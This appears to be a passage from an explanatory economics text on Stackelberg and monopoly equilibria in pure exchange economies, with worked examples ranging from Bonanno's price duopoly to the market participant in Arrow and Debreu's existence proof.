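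In this version the order of moves is essential. Suppose the monopolist and the small traders make their offers at the same time, and the price is the total amount of good 2 offered divided by the total amount of good 1 offered. If the small traders offer 0.364 units of good 2, the monopolist receives all of it whether it offers 0.209 units of good 1 or any smaller positive amount, so it always does better by offering less. Busetto and colleagues prove that the simultaneous game has no Nash equilibrium with trade. If the monopolist moves first and the small traders see its offer, the subgame-perfect outcomes are exactly the monopoly outcomes.

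There must also be many small B traders. A single B who saw 0.209 units on offer could collect them all for a tiny amount of good 2, whereas each small trader gets only a share in proportion to what they put in.

Another drawback of choosing a quantity is that several prices may balance it. The leader then needs a rule for predicting which price will come about, as it did for ties on the toll road. Naming the price avoids this problem because B has only one best bundle at each price. Turchet's *Monopoly equilibrium and elasticity of substitution* shows that the two approaches lead to the same result if each quantity corresponds to exactly one price, as in the example here. Busetto and colleagues leave the price-setting monopolist to future research.

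*Antitrust in the Edgeworth Box* shows that the numerical example is typical when each quantity has only one price and demand is smooth. Compared with a market-clearing equilibrium, the monopolist is never worse off, its price is never lower, it never sells more, and no small trader is better off. The outcome is Pareto efficient only if it is also a market-clearing equilibrium, which happens exactly when the monopolist sells everything it owns. Busetto and colleagues apply this to a dispute over whether courts should use antitrust law to protect efficiency or consumers. The two standards agree in this model, since a monopolist who holds back some of its good both wastes resources and harms the small traders. This is partly because the monopolist can name only the price. If it could name the whole trade, the outcome would be efficient but would still harm consumers.

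### Tastes for which no price is best

Now give B the Cobb–Douglas utility $\sqrt{x_1x_2}$ and leave A's utility as it was. B then spends half of its wealth on good 1 at every price. It buys $1/(2p)$ units, and A always receives half a unit of good 2. All that a higher price does is let A keep more of good 1:

$$F(p) = \sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{2p}} + \sqrt{\frac12}$$

A's utility is 1.414 at a price of 1, 1.682 at 10 and 1.705 at 100. It approaches 1.707 as the price rises but never reaches it. If A stops selling, it receives nothing and its utility falls to 1. There is no best price, so there is no Stackelberg equilibrium. The toll company had a similar problem when ties went against it, but a sensible toll brought in almost all of the maximum, whereas A's near-best prices have no upper limit.

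The market-clearing equilibrium still exists after the change, because at a price of 1, B wants to buy half a unit and a price-taking A wants to sell half a unit.

Turchet traces the failure to the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly a trader shifts from one good to the other when their relative price changes. If a 1% rise in the relative price of good 1 makes the trader cut the ratio of good 1 to good 2 by 2%, the elasticity is 2. The utility function $\sqrt{x_1} + \sqrt{x_2}$ has an elasticity of 2, and Cobb–Douglas utility has an elasticity of 1. If all the small traders have the same constant elasticity, and it is 1 or less, a monopolist has no best price, whatever its own tastes. As the elasticity grows without limit, the monopolist's price approaches the market-clearing price, because buyers who see the two goods as nearly interchangeable will not pay a markup.

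A minority of inelastic buyers can be enough to leave the monopolist without a best price. In one of Turchet's examples, a tenth of the small traders have Cobb–Douglas tastes and the rest are much more sensitive to price. The Cobb–Douglas traders give 0.05 units of good 2 at any price, and the monopolist, who values its own good highly, always prefers to sell a little less for that 0.05. The result depends on the monopolist's tastes. With A's utility function and the same buyers, a monopolist would get a utility of 1.376 at a price of 1 and only about 1.224 at extremely high prices, so it would have a best price.

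Rival sellers can also restore an equilibrium. Busetto and colleagues give an example in which everyone has Cobb–Douglas tastes. The monopolist owns one unit of good 1, small price-taking sellers together own another half unit, and small buyers together own half a unit of good 2. The monopolist now offers 0.309 units, and the price is 0.447, compared with 0.333 in the market-clearing equilibrium. If the monopolist offered almost nothing, the buyers' good 2 would go to its rivals.

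### The unit in which a firm measures profit

A maximizes utility, whereas most models of firms assume that they maximize profit. In a closed economy, that assumption raises the question of what to measure profit in. Bonanno's (1990) survey of imperfect competition in general equilibrium gives an example with three goods, in which a firm makes good 1 at no cost. If the firm raises its output from 1 to 2, the money prices of the three goods change from (2, 2, 1) to (1, 1, 2).

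| | Output of 1 | Output of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of good 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Price of good 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Price of good 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Profit in money | 2 | 2 |
| Profit in units of good 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Profit in units of good 3 | 2 | 1 |

With the same technology and demand, a firm should expand if it keeps its accounts in good 2 but not if it keeps them in good 3. If it keeps them in money, expanding makes no difference.

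Gabszewicz and Vial found this problem in 1972. In their model, firms choose outputs and pay their suppliers of labour and other resources in goods. The suppliers then trade these goods at market-clearing prices, which the firms foresee. Gabszewicz and Vial showed by example that changing the unit can make an equilibrium stop being one. They wrote that anyone who rejected their theory for this reason would also have to reject the usual analysis of imperfect competition in a single market.

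Market-clearing equilibria do not depend on the unit in which firms measure profit. A price-taking firm treats the price of good 2 as fixed, so converting its profit into good 2 divides the profit from every plan by the same number and leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. A firm with market power changes that price through its choice of plan, so the conversion can change the ranking. The sellers in the earlier sections could count their profits in money because their decisions did not affect the prices of the goods their owners might buy.

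A leader who maximizes utility avoids this problem because its utility depends on the goods it ends up with, not on how they are priced. In the two-good economy, at a price of $p$, everything A owns after the trade is worth $p$ units of good 2, or 1 unit of good 1. Maximizing wealth would not lead A to the price of 1.745, because its wealth measured in good 2 always rises with the price, and its wealth measured in good 1 is the same at every price.

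This solution works when the firm has a single owner. Hart, whom Bonanno quotes, pointed out that owners with different tastes disagree about what their firm should do. In the three-good example, an owner who consumes only good 2 wants the firm to expand, while one who consumes only good 3 does not. Bonanno knew of no satisfactory way to combine their preferences into one objective. Busetto and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no general equilibrium model of monopoly with production that had overcome this problem, which is why they study pure exchange. Even if each firm has one owner who maximizes utility, an economy with several firms that have market power may have no equilibrium.

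Negishi's 1961 model, the first of its kind, avoids the problem differently. Each powerful firm believes that its output affects only the prices of the goods it has power over, so it can measure profit in any of the other goods. But the firm's beliefs may be wrong, and almost any allocation can then be an equilibrium. Bonanno cites Gary-Bobo's proof that this holds for every feasible allocation in which every firm produces something and none makes a loss, provided the beliefs can be chosen freely. Firms with correct beliefs would need to know much more. When one firm changes its price, demand for other goods shifts, which changes their prices and people's incomes, and these changes in turn affect demand for the firm's own product. Arrow concluded that even a lone monopolist would need "a full general equilibrium model of the economy". In the two-good economy, A needs to know only B's demand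 function, since there are no other prices.

### What happens as traders multiply

Adding buyers does not by itself reduce a leader's market power. If A owned $n$ units of good 1 and faced $n$ traders like B, all quantities would be $n$ times as large and A would still charge 1.745. The monopolist in Busetto and colleagues' model faces infinitely many traders and keeps its market power.

Adding sellers is different. Suppose there are $n$ traders like A and $n$ like B. One of the sellers names the price, the others take it as given and sell all they want, and the leader serves the remaining demand:

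$$q = \frac{n}{p(1+p)} - \frac{(n-1)p}{1+p}$$

| Number of sellers | Leader's price | Leader's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.745 | 1.493 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 1.426 |
| 10 | 1.0025 | 1.4147 |
| Market clears | 1 | 1.4142 |

Adding a single rival removes nine tenths of the markup, and for large $n$ the price exceeds 1 by only about $1/(4n^2)$. With ten sellers, a leader who raised the price from 1 to 1.01 would lose about a fifth of its sales. Buyers would want only about 1.5% less in total, but the leader would bear the whole reduction, and the other nine sellers would also offer slightly more. With two sellers, the one who takes the price as given gets a utility of 1.439, more than the leader, because it sells as much as it likes while the leader sells less to keep the price up.

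The rapid convergence here depends on the other sellers being price-takers. In most published work on Stackelberg equilibrium in exchange economies, all traders act strategically and choose quantities, which is harder to analyse. Julien and Tricou (2010), in *Oligopoly equilibria 'à la Stackelberg' in pure exchange economies*, define two such equilibria, derive results on their limits and on welfare, and compare them with Cournot and market-clearing equilibria in one simple economy. Julien (2012), in *On Stackelberg competition in strategic multilateral exchange*, also studies convergence to the market-clearing equilibrium within an example. Both papers' results are for particular examples rather than exchange economies in general. For oligopolists who choose at the same time, Bonnisseau and Florig (2003), in *Existence and optimality of oligopoly equilibria in linear exchange economies*,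 show more generally that equilibria converge to the market-clearing one as copies of every trader are added, for a class of economies with linear utilities.

Stackelberg equilibria must exist before one can ask where they converge. Julien (2017), in *Hierarchical competition and heterogeneous behavior in noncooperative oligopoly markets*, notes that the earlier papers computed equilibria without proving that they exist. Julien (2021), in *Noncooperative oligopoly equilibrium in markets with hierarchical competition*, proves that an equilibrium with trade exists in two-good economies with finitely many leaders and followers on both sides of the market, under conditions on tastes and on the followers' responses.

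Two difficulties complicate the proof. First, the best responses of several followers may not combine into a single prediction that the leaders can use, so Julien adds a condition under which the followers' actions are a smooth function of the leaders' choices. Second, when everyone offers quantities, no trade at all is always an equilibrium, because a trader who offers something while nobody offers anything in return gets nothing for it. In a two-stage market, trade can also break down in just one stage, so that only the leaders or only the followers exchange goods. The second difficulty does not arise when a leader names a price to a buyer like B, who buys something at any price.

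## Two price-setting firms with two-peaked profits

A single leader's profit can have any number of peaks, and the leader will still have a best price, provided that profit is a continuous function of the price and the price has to lie in a closed, bounded range. (The trader who faced Cobb–Douglas buyers had no best price because nothing limited how high it could go.)

However, when profits have more than one peak, two firms that set prices at the same time may have no equilibrium. A slight change in its rival's price can make a firm with two profit peaks jump from one to the other, so there may be no pair of prices at which each firm's price is its best response to the other's.

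Profit can have two peaks when a seller serves two ordinary groups of customers. Suppose a seller without costs serves one group that buys $10 - p$ units and another that buys $3(4 - p)$ units up to a price of 4 and nothing above it. Profit peaks at 30.25 with a price of 2.75, where both groups buy, and again at 25 with a price of 5, where only the first group does. *Non-concave Profit, Multiple Equilibria and Catastrophes in Monopolistic Competition* (Kokovin, Gorn and Zhelobodko, 2013) gives such mixtures of customers as a reason to stop assuming that profit is concave.

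### Bonanno's duopoly

Bonanno (1988), in *Oligopoly Equilibria When Firms Have Local Knowledge of Demand*, constructed a price duopoly without a Nash equilibrium. Production is free, and the two firms sell

$$q_1 = 93 - 52p_1 + 12p_1^2 - p_1^3 + p_2$$

$$q_2 = \begin{cases} 3 + 0.74p_1 - p_2 & \text{if } p_2 \le 1 + 0.68p_1 \\ 2.5 + 0.4p_1 - 0.5p_2 & \text{if } p_2 > 1 + 0.68p_1 \end{cases}$$

Each firm sells less as its own price rises and more as its rival's price rises. The curvature of demand is unusual because Firm 2 loses one unit of sales for each increase of 1 in its price up to the threshold, but only half a unit beyond it.

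Firm 2 therefore has two candidates for its best price. On the first line of its demand, profit peaks at a price of $1.5 + 0.37p_1$, and on the second at $2.5 + 0.4p_1$. The profits at these peaks are

$$(1.5 + 0.37p_1)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12(2.5 + 0.4p_1)^2$$

Firm 2's two peak profits are equal, at 6.95, when $p_1$ is about 3.07. If firm 1 charges less than that, firm 2 earns more at the high price. As $p_1$ rises past 3.07, firm 2's best price drops from 3.73 to 2.64, because an increase of 1 in $p_1$ adds 0.74 units to firm 2's sales at the low price but only 0.4 at the high one.

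Firm 1's profit, after some rearranging, is

$$64 - \big((p_1 - 3)^2 - 1\big)^2 + (p_2 - 3)\,p_1$$

When firm 2 charges exactly 3, the last term is zero, and firm 1 earns 64 at a price of 2 or 4 but only 63 at a price of 3. If firm 2 charges a little less than 3, the last term makes high prices less profitable, so firm 1 charges just under 2. If firm 2 charges a little more than 3, firm 1 charges just over 4.

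So firm 1 wants to charge a high price when firm 2 does, while firm 2 wants to charge a low price when firm 1 charges a high one. Suppose firm 1 starts at 2.00 and the firms take turns adjusting their prices. Firm 2 responds with 3.30, firm 1 with 4.04, firm 2 with 2.99, and firm 1 returns to 2.00. The cycle then repeats, because at any pair of prices at least one firm gains by changing its own.

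There are four pairs at which neither firm gains from a small change. Bonanno calls these local Nash equilibria. At each of them one firm could gain by jumping to its other peak:

| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Profitable jump | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.91 | 2.21 | Firm 2 to 3.27 | 0.46 |
| 2.04 | 3.32 | Firm 1 to 4.04 | 0.63 |
| 4.00 | 2.98 | Firm 1 to 2.00 | 0.04 |
| 4.12 | 4.15 | Firm 2 to 3.02 | 0.54 |

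Firms that learn about demand only through small price experiments could settle at any of the four. If they fit a straight line to what they observe, they can do worse. Suppose firm 2 charges 3 and firm 1 experiments with prices near 3. Firm 1 finds that it sells 21 units at a price of 3, and 7 fewer for each increase of 1 in price. It concludes that 3 is its best price, although 3 is the worst price between 2 and 4. Bonanno and Zeeman proved in 1985 that an equilibrium based on such straight-line estimates exists for almost any demand, but it may leave firms at a local minimum of their true profits.

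The prices 4.00 and 2.98 are very nearly an equilibrium, since firm 1 would gain only 0.04 by changing its price, on a profit of about 64. If the constant in the first line of firm 2's demand were 3.05 instead of 3, and the threshold moved to match, there would be an exact equilibrium at about 4.00 and 3.01. The example shows that an equilibrium doesn't always exist, but it's weak evidence that real prices would keep cycling, because a small cost of changing prices would stop them.

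If both firms were price-takers, the market would clear at prices of zero, and buyers would take 93 units from firm 1 and 3 from firm 2.

### The same duopoly with a leader

Letting one firm commit first restores an equilibrium. If firm 2 leads, it charges about 3.12, which is above the point where firm 1 switches, and firm 1 responds with 4.02. If firm 1 leads, its best price is 3.07, where firm 2 is indifferent between its two peaks. Firm 1 then earns 65.25 if firm 2 chooses the high price and 61.89 if it chooses the low one, so this equilibrium relies on the optimistic rule for ties, as in the toll road example. Under the pessimistic rule, firm 1 can get close to 65.25 but not reach it.

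| | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 leads | 65.25 | 6.95 |
| Firm 2 leads | 64.50 | 8.89 |

Both firms would rather lead, whereas both preferred to follow in the duopoly with linear demand.

### Whether ordinary tastes rule this out

Bonanno concedes that the demand curves are artificial and may depend on odd preferences. These curves could not come from buyers who all value the two goods in money. With such buyers, $p_2$ would affect firm 1's sales at the same rate as $p_1$ affects firm 2's, but here the rates are 1 and either 0.74 or 0.4.

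Roberts and Sonnenschein (1977) showed more generally, in *On the Foundations of the Theory of Monopolistic Competition*, that ordinary preferences do not prevent the problem. They constructed entire economies that satisfy the standard assumptions, including convex preferences and technology, but have no equilibrium among the firms. Demand in these economies has convex stretches, which give profits more than one peak. The problem arises whether firms choose prices or quantities.

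One buyer is enough to show why the standard assumptions don't help. If $q$ units are worth $v(q)$ in money, the seller can charge $v'(q)$ per unit, so its revenue is $q\,v'(q)$. The second derivative of revenue is

$$2v''(q) + q\,v'''(q)$$

Concave tastes make $v''$ negative but put no limit on $v'''$. Where $v'''$ is large enough, revenue is convex, and profit can have a second peak. By contrast, assumptions about tastes, technology and initial stocks are enough to guarantee that a market-clearing equilibrium exists.

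*The Foundation of the Theory of Monopolistic Competition Revisited* (1994) shows that a complication from the previous section also affects Roberts and Sonnenschein's duopoly. Its equilibria depend on how one normalizes prices, which amounts to choosing the unit in which firms count profit.

Theorists have usually dealt with the problem by assuming that profits are quasi-concave. If profits are also continuous and prices bounded, each firm's best prices form an interval, and a standard fixed-point theorem yields an equilibrium. Benassy (1989) notes in *Monopolistic Competition* that some later authors instead derive quasi-concavity from assumptions about how tastes vary across consumers. This approach is more informative because one can compare its assumptions with data on customers.

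Limited capacity can create a second peak in a firm's profit even when demand is linear. Edgeworth made this point in 1897 about firms selling identical goods. Suppose buyers want $12 - p$ units at price $p$, production is free, and each of two firms can make at most 8 units. If both charge zero, either can raise its price to 2, sell to the buyers its rival cannot supply, and earn 4. But at any shared positive price, each gains by slightly undercutting the other. Starting from 2, they undercut each other until the price reaches 0.5, where selling 8 units brings in only 4, and then one of them jumps back to 2.

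Making the goods different only partly solves this. When a firm raises its price, some of its customers turn to rivals, but once the rivals reach the most they are willing to supply, the remaining customers have to stay. The firm's demand then becomes less sensitive to price, which puts a kink in its profit at that point. Benassy shows that with identical costs and symmetric tastes, the usual equilibrium still exists if the rivals' combined spare capacity is at least as large as one firm's output.

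### Randomized prices

When no equilibrium in pure strategies exists, economists usually let firms randomize. Glicksberg proved in 1952 that an equilibrium in mixed strategies exists whenever payoffs are continuous and each player chooses from a closed, bounded range. Dasgupta and Maskin extended this result in 1986 to many games in which payoffs jump, as they do when a small price cut wins all of a rival's customers.

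Bonanno's duopoly has an equilibrium of this kind that one can find by hand. Let firm 2 charge 3 for certain. Firm 1 is then indifferent between 2 and 4, so it is willing to draw its price at random. If it charges 2 with probability $w$ and 4 otherwise, firm 2's expected profit at prices between 2.36 and 3.72 is

$$p_2\big[w(3.3 - 0.5p_2) + (1-w)(5.96 - p_2)\big]$$

Firm 2's expected profit in this range peaks at $p_2 = (5.96 - 2.66w)/(2 - w)$, which equals 3 when $w = 2/17$. Its expected profit is then 8.47, more than at any price outside the range. So there is an equilibrium in which firm 2 charges 3 and firm 1 charges 4 about 88% of the time and 2 the rest of the time.

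Like the leader in Bagwell's game, firm 1 has no reason of its own to use exactly these probabilities. The prices would also have to stay fixed for a while, because once firm 2 saw that firm 1 had drawn a price of 2, it would want to raise its own price to 3.30. Bonanno regards mixed strategies as far from satisfactory, for reasons that game theorists had already raised.

In some other economies, randomizing does not help. Dierker and Grodal gave an example in 1986 with two firms that choose quantities, after which consumers trade at market-clearing prices. The problem arises because the same outputs can be compatible with several market-clearing prices. It does not come from two-peaked profits, since each firm has at most one best response to any definite plan by the other. For example, only a high price might clear the market at low output, only a low price at high output, and either price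 in between. Any rule for selecting the price then has to jump somewhere in the middle range, and Dierker and Grodal found jumps that leave no equilibrium even in mixed strategies. In a second example, each firm has a single owner and maximizes that owner's utility, so the result doesn't depend on the unit of profit.

With very many small firms, there can be an equilibrium in which each firm sets a definite price. In Kokovin and colleagues' model, no firm can affect the market by itself, and all firms face the same intensity of competition. When that intensity makes two outputs equally profitable, some firms choose the small output and the rest the large one, in proportions that balance the market. These proportions replace the probabilities used in a duopoly. However, a tiny increase in the number of consumers can then move all firms from one output to the other. In one numerical example,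 the number of firms rises tenfold and the price doubles at such a point.

### An electricity network with an operator who responds

Two leaders' best responses can fail to meet in the same way, even if each leader has a well-behaved cost and faces linear demand. *Equilibria in Network-Constrained Markets with a System Operator* (Como, Fagnani and colleagues, 2025) studies electricity producers in separate markets joined by lines of limited capacity. A grid operator moves power between the markets to maximize the power's value to buyers.

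In their example, producer 1 sells in market 1 at a price of $1 - z_1$, and producer 2 sells in market 2 at a price of $2 - 2z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the amounts consumed in each market. Making $x$ units costs either producer $x^2$. The operator sends power from market 1 to market 2 until the prices are equal or the line is full.

If the producers and the operator all choose at the same time, each producer takes the flow along the line as given. Its profit is then concave in its output, and there is exactly one equilibrium at every line capacity. With a capacity of 0.25, the line is full and the producers make 0.3125 and 0.25 units.

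The producers now choose first, knowing how the operator will respond. While the line is full, an extra unit from producer 2 stays in market 2 and lowers the price there by 2. Once the line has room, the operator reduces the flow into market 2 by 2/3 of a unit for each extra unit that producer 2 makes, so the price falls by only 2/3. The price producer 2 receives therefore falls steeply at low outputs and more slowly at high ones, with a kink where the line stops being full. Firm 2's demand in Bonanno's duopoly has the same shape.

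Producer 2 can either make little, which keeps the line full and the local price high, or make more and compete in what is effectively one joint market. At a capacity of 0.25, the better option depends on producer 1's output:

| Producer 1's output | Producer 2's best profit with a full line | Producer 2's best profit with room on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3125 | 0.1875 (output 0.25) | 0.1898 (output 0.3375) |
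| 0.3333 | 0.1875 (output 0.25) | 0.1852 (output 0.3333) |

The outcome with a full line is not an equilibrium, because producer 2 would increase its output when producer 1 makes 0.3125. Nor is the outcome in which both make 1/3 and the line has spare capacity, because producer 2 would cut back to 0.25. Como and colleagues show that no pure-strategy equilibrium exists for capacities between about 0.245 and 0.255. Profits are continuous, so an equilibrium in mixed strategies exists.

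Outside this narrow range, buyers can pay less when the operator moves after the producers. With a line capacity of 0.28 or more, the price in both markets is 0.96 if everyone chooses at once and 0.89 if the operator responds to the producers. Price-taking producers would make 0.4 units each, the price would be 0.80, and only 0.2 units would flow along the line. A market-clearing equilibrium therefore exists even at the capacities for which price-setting producers have no equilibrium. Como and colleagues acknowledge that their simultaneous model may overstate markups. It also fits actual auctions less well than the sequential model, since the operator in Italy's day-ahead market decides which bids to accept after the session has closed.

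### When several leaders have an equilibrium

An even simpler failure comes from Pang and Fukushima, whose 2005 example Kulkarni and Shanbhag (2014), in *An Existence Result for Hierarchical Stackelberg v/s Stackelberg Games*, discuss. Two leaders choose numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and a follower then supplies whatever is missing from a total of 1:

$$y = \max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

Leader 1 minimizes $\frac12x_1 + y$, so it chooses $1 - x_2$, just enough that the follower supplies nothing. Leader 2 maximizes $\frac12x_2 + y$. As $x_2$ rises, this payoff falls until the follower supplies nothing and then rises, so leader 2's best choice is either 0 or 1. It chooses 0 if $x_1$ is below 1/2 and 1 if $x_1$ is above 1/2. But leader 1 responds to 0 with 1 and to 1 with 0, so no pair of choices is an equilibrium.

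Kulkarni and Shanbhag identify a class of games with several leaders in which an equilibrium exists if a single function has a minimum, as with one leader. In these games, each leader's cost is the sum of two parts. The first part involves the follower's response and is the same for every leader. The second depends only on the leaders' choices, and when one leader changes its choice, the second part of its cost changes by the same amount as some function common to all the leaders. Adding this common function to the first part gives the single function, and any choices that minimize it form an equilibrium.

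Pang and Fukushima's game fails this test because leader 1 wants the follower to supply less and leader 2 wants it to supply more. If leader 2 also wanted the follower to supply less, and so minimized $-\frac12x_2 + y$, there would be an equilibrium with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$.

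## The imaginary price-setter in Arrow and Debreu's proof

In a market-clearing equilibrium, nobody sets a price or tries to predict how others will respond. But Arrow and Debreu proved that such an equilibrium exists by turning the economy into something very close to a game, with an extra player who chooses the prices. Market-clearing equilibria are the Nash equilibria of this game, in a slightly extended sense. The game leads to a different outcome if the extra player moves first and foresees the others' responses.

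Geanakoplos recounts in *Kenneth Arrow's Contributions to General Equilibrium* that Arrow and Debreu each read Nash's 1950 existence proof and independently realized that a similar proof should work for markets. One obstacle was that players in Nash's games have fixed options, whereas prices determine what a consumer can afford. Arrow gave each consumer an opponent, an "anti-consumer", who punished overspending. Debreu instead changed the definition of a game and added a player who sets prices. When they found that they were proving essentially the same theorem, they worked together to improve Debreu's version.

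### When one player's choice limits another's

Arrow and Debreu call the modified game an abstract economy. Each player $i$ chooses an action $a_i$ and has a payoff $f_i$ that may depend on everyone's actions, as in an ordinary game. In addition, the other players' actions $a_{-i}$ determine which actions are open to player $i$. Call this set $A_i(a_{-i})$. An equilibrium is a list of actions $a^*$ in which each player's action is permitted and no permitted alternative is better:

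$$f_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}^*) \ge f_i(a_i, a_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every } a_i \text{ in } A_i(a_{-i}^*)$$

If the permitted sets never change, this is Nash's definition. Economists and computer scientists now call the general version a generalized Nash equilibrium, and often call the abstract economy a pseudo-game.

Goktas and Greenwald (2021), in *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games*, explain why Arrow and Debreu's model with a price-setter is not quite a game. If the players choose at the same time, their choices may be incompatible. Suppose a consumer with an income of 10 orders 5 units, expecting a price of 2, while another player sets the price at 3. The bill is 15, which is more than the consumer's income, and the model doesn't define what happens next. In equilibrium, all the choices are compatible by definition.

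### The market participant

Arrow and Debreu's abstract economy has three kinds of player. They call the one who sets prices the market participant.

| Player | Chooses | From | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer $i$ | A bundle $x_i$ | The bundles the consumer can afford | Utility $u_i(x_i)$ |
| Producer $j$ | A production plan $y_j$ | The technically possible plans | Profit $p \cdot y_j$ |
| Market participant | Prices $p$ | Non-negative prices that add up to 1 | Value of excess demand $p \cdot z$ |

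Only the consumers' options depend on what others choose. Making prices add up to 1 just fixes the unit of account, since doubling every price changes nobody's options. A producer could choose a plan with such large losses that its owners could not afford anything, so Arrow and Debreu count a consumer's total dividends as zero if they would otherwise be negative. This makes no difference in equilibrium, because a producer can always shut down and lose nothing.

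*Tâtonnement in Homothetic Fisher Markets* (2023) describes the market participant as someone who buys goods and resells them at a profit. If this participant could buy everything on offer and sell everything people ask for, its profit would be $p \cdot z$, the value of demand minus the value of supply.

The market participant takes these quantities as given. Suppose people want 3 more units of good 1 than there are, and 1 unit of good 2 is left over. Prices of 0.5 and 0.5 then give the market participant a payoff of $0.5 \cdot 3 - 0.5 \cdot 1 = 1$, while prices of 1 and 0 give it 3. It gains by raising the price of scarce goods and cutting the price of goods in surplus. Arrow and Debreu point out that this is the classical law of supply and demand, but they chose this payoff because it makes the equilibria of the abstract economy exactly the market-clearing ones.

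In an equilibrium of the abstract economy, producers and consumers do their best at the given prices, and the prices are non-negative and not all zero, so the first three conditions for market clearing hold. Proving the fourth, that no good is in excess demand and any good in surplus is free, takes two steps.

First, every consumer spends their whole income. Arrow and Debreu assume that there is always a slightly different bundle that the consumer would like better, so a consumer with money left over could afford an improvement. If $w_i$ is consumer $i$'s initial stock of goods, adding up all the budgets gives

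$$\sum_i p \cdot x_i = \sum_i p \cdot w_i + \sum_j p \cdot y_j, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p \cdot z = 0$$

This is Walras' law: the total value of excess demand is zero.

Second, the market participant also chooses its prices optimally, so with these quantities no other prices would give it more than zero. It could set the price of one good to 1 and all other prices to zero, which would earn it exactly the excess demand for that good. So no good can be in excess demand. Since the values of the excess demands also add up to zero, any good in surplus must have a price of zero.

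Conversely, if the market clears, no good is in excess demand, so no list of non-negative prices can make $p \cdot z$ positive. The market-clearing prices make it zero, which is the most the market participant can get.

### Why second peaks do not appear

The last step is to show that the abstract economy has an equilibrium, which is a list of actions, one for each player, in which every action is a best response to the others. According to Debreu, the proof ultimately rests on a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1941. The theorem guarantees an equilibrium if the possible actions form a closed, bounded and convex set, each player's best responses form a convex set, and these responses vary without sudden breaks. In Bonanno's duopoly, which has no equilibrium in definite prices, firm 2 has two best responses to one of firm 1's prices, 2.64 and 3.73, and every price between them is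 worse. Such gaps between best responses cannot occur when payoffs are quasi-concave.

Each player in the abstract economy has a payoff that is quasi-concave in its own action. For consumers this follows from an assumption about tastes. Producers' profits are linear in their plans, and the market participant's payoff is linear in prices, because each player treats everything it does not choose as fixed. In the earlier markets, second peaks appeared when a firm took into account how its own choice would change what others bought or charged. No player does that here. The market participant takes excess demand as given when it chooses prices, so its payoff is linear even though excess demand may be a very irregular function of prices.

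Arrow and Debreu use convexity again to deal with unlimited demands. The existence theorem requires bounded choices, but a consumer might ask for endless amounts of a free good. They therefore restrict everyone to a box large enough that any bundle or plan the economy could sustain lies well inside it. They then show that the box does not affect the result. If a consumer could afford a better bundle outside the box, a small move towards it from the equilibrium bundle would already be an improvement inside the box. The argument would fail for a consumer whose preferences had two separate peaks, because the first steps towards the higher peak might make the consumer worse off.

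The theorem also requires that a consumer's options not change abruptly with prices, which is why Arrow and Debreu's first result assumes that everyone has some of every good to sell. Someone who owns one unit of good 1 and nothing else can afford at most one unit of it at any positive price, but can have any amount once it is free. Owning a little of something else removes this jump, because the amount of good 1 the person can afford then grows steadily as its price falls. The assumption is sufficient but not necessary. In the earlier example, traders A and B each own only one good, and their market still clears at a price of 1.

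Price-taking does not remove every kind of non-concavity. Arrow and Debreu also assume that production sets are convex, which rules out economies of scale. Suppose a price-taking firm can make up to 10 units after paying a fixed cost of 20, and has no other costs. It makes nothing at prices below 2 and 10 units at prices above 2. At exactly 2, it is indifferent between making 0 and 10 units but would lose money on any amount in between. If buyers want $7 - p$ units, they want 5 at a price of 2, so no price clears the market.

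### If the price-setter moves first

In Arrow and Debreu's construction, everyone chooses at once. If the market participant instead commits to prices before the others respond, as in a Stackelberg equilibrium, the model is easier to interpret because consumers know their budgets before they choose.

In an abstract economy, moving first can help a player by limiting what the others can do. In an example from Goktas and Greenwald, the first player chooses $x$ to minimize $x^2 + y + 1$, and the second chooses $y$ to maximize it. Both numbers must lie between −1 and 1, and $x + y$ may not exceed zero. In the generalized Nash equilibria, $x$ is between −1 and 0, $y$ equals $-x$, and $x^2 + y + 1$ is between 1 and 3. If the first player leads, it chooses $x = 1/2$, which forces $y$ down to $-1/2$ and reduces $x^2 + y + 1$ to 3/4.

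The market participant gains nothing from moving first. Let $z(p)$ be excess demand when consumers and producers respond to prices $p$. Its reduced objective is

$$F(p) = p \cdot z(p)$$

By Walras' law, the value of excess demand is zero at every price at which everyone has a best response, whether or not the market clears. An imaginary price-setter who maximized this value and foresaw the responses would therefore be indifferent among all such prices.

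The exchange between A and B shows this in numbers. When $p$ is the price of good 1 in units of good 2, excess demand is $1/p - 1$ for good 1 and $p - 1$ for good 2, so

$$F(p) = p\left(\frac1p - 1\right) + (p - 1) = 0$$

The last column of the table gives the most the market participant could earn by changing prices, with the quantities fixed and the two prices adding up to 1.

| Price of good 1 | Excess demand for good 1 | Excess demand for good 2 | Value of excess demand | Best value with quantities fixed |
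|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | −0.75 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.75 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A price-setter who takes quantities as given expects to gain by changing any price except 1, so 1 is the only equilibrium price. If the price-setter instead foresees how quantities will respond, its payoff is zero at every price, and every positive price is a Stackelberg equilibrium price. The Stackelberg condition therefore doesn't distinguish the market-clearing price from any other positive price.

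The slope formula for a leader separates the two effects of a higher price:

$$F'(p) = \underbrace{\left(\frac1p - 1\right)}_{\text{quantities fixed}} + \underbrace{\left(1 - \frac1p\right)}_{\text{quantities respond}} = 0$$

The first term is the excess demand for good 1. At a price of 0.5 it is +1, so the market participant would like to raise the price. But a higher price also changes what A and B want, which lowers the market participant's payoff by exactly as much as the first term raises it. The equilibrium of the abstract economy requires only the first term to be zero, which is the same as requiring the market to clear.

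Trader A is not indifferent when naming the price, because A cares about the goods it ends up with. A therefore chooses 1.745.

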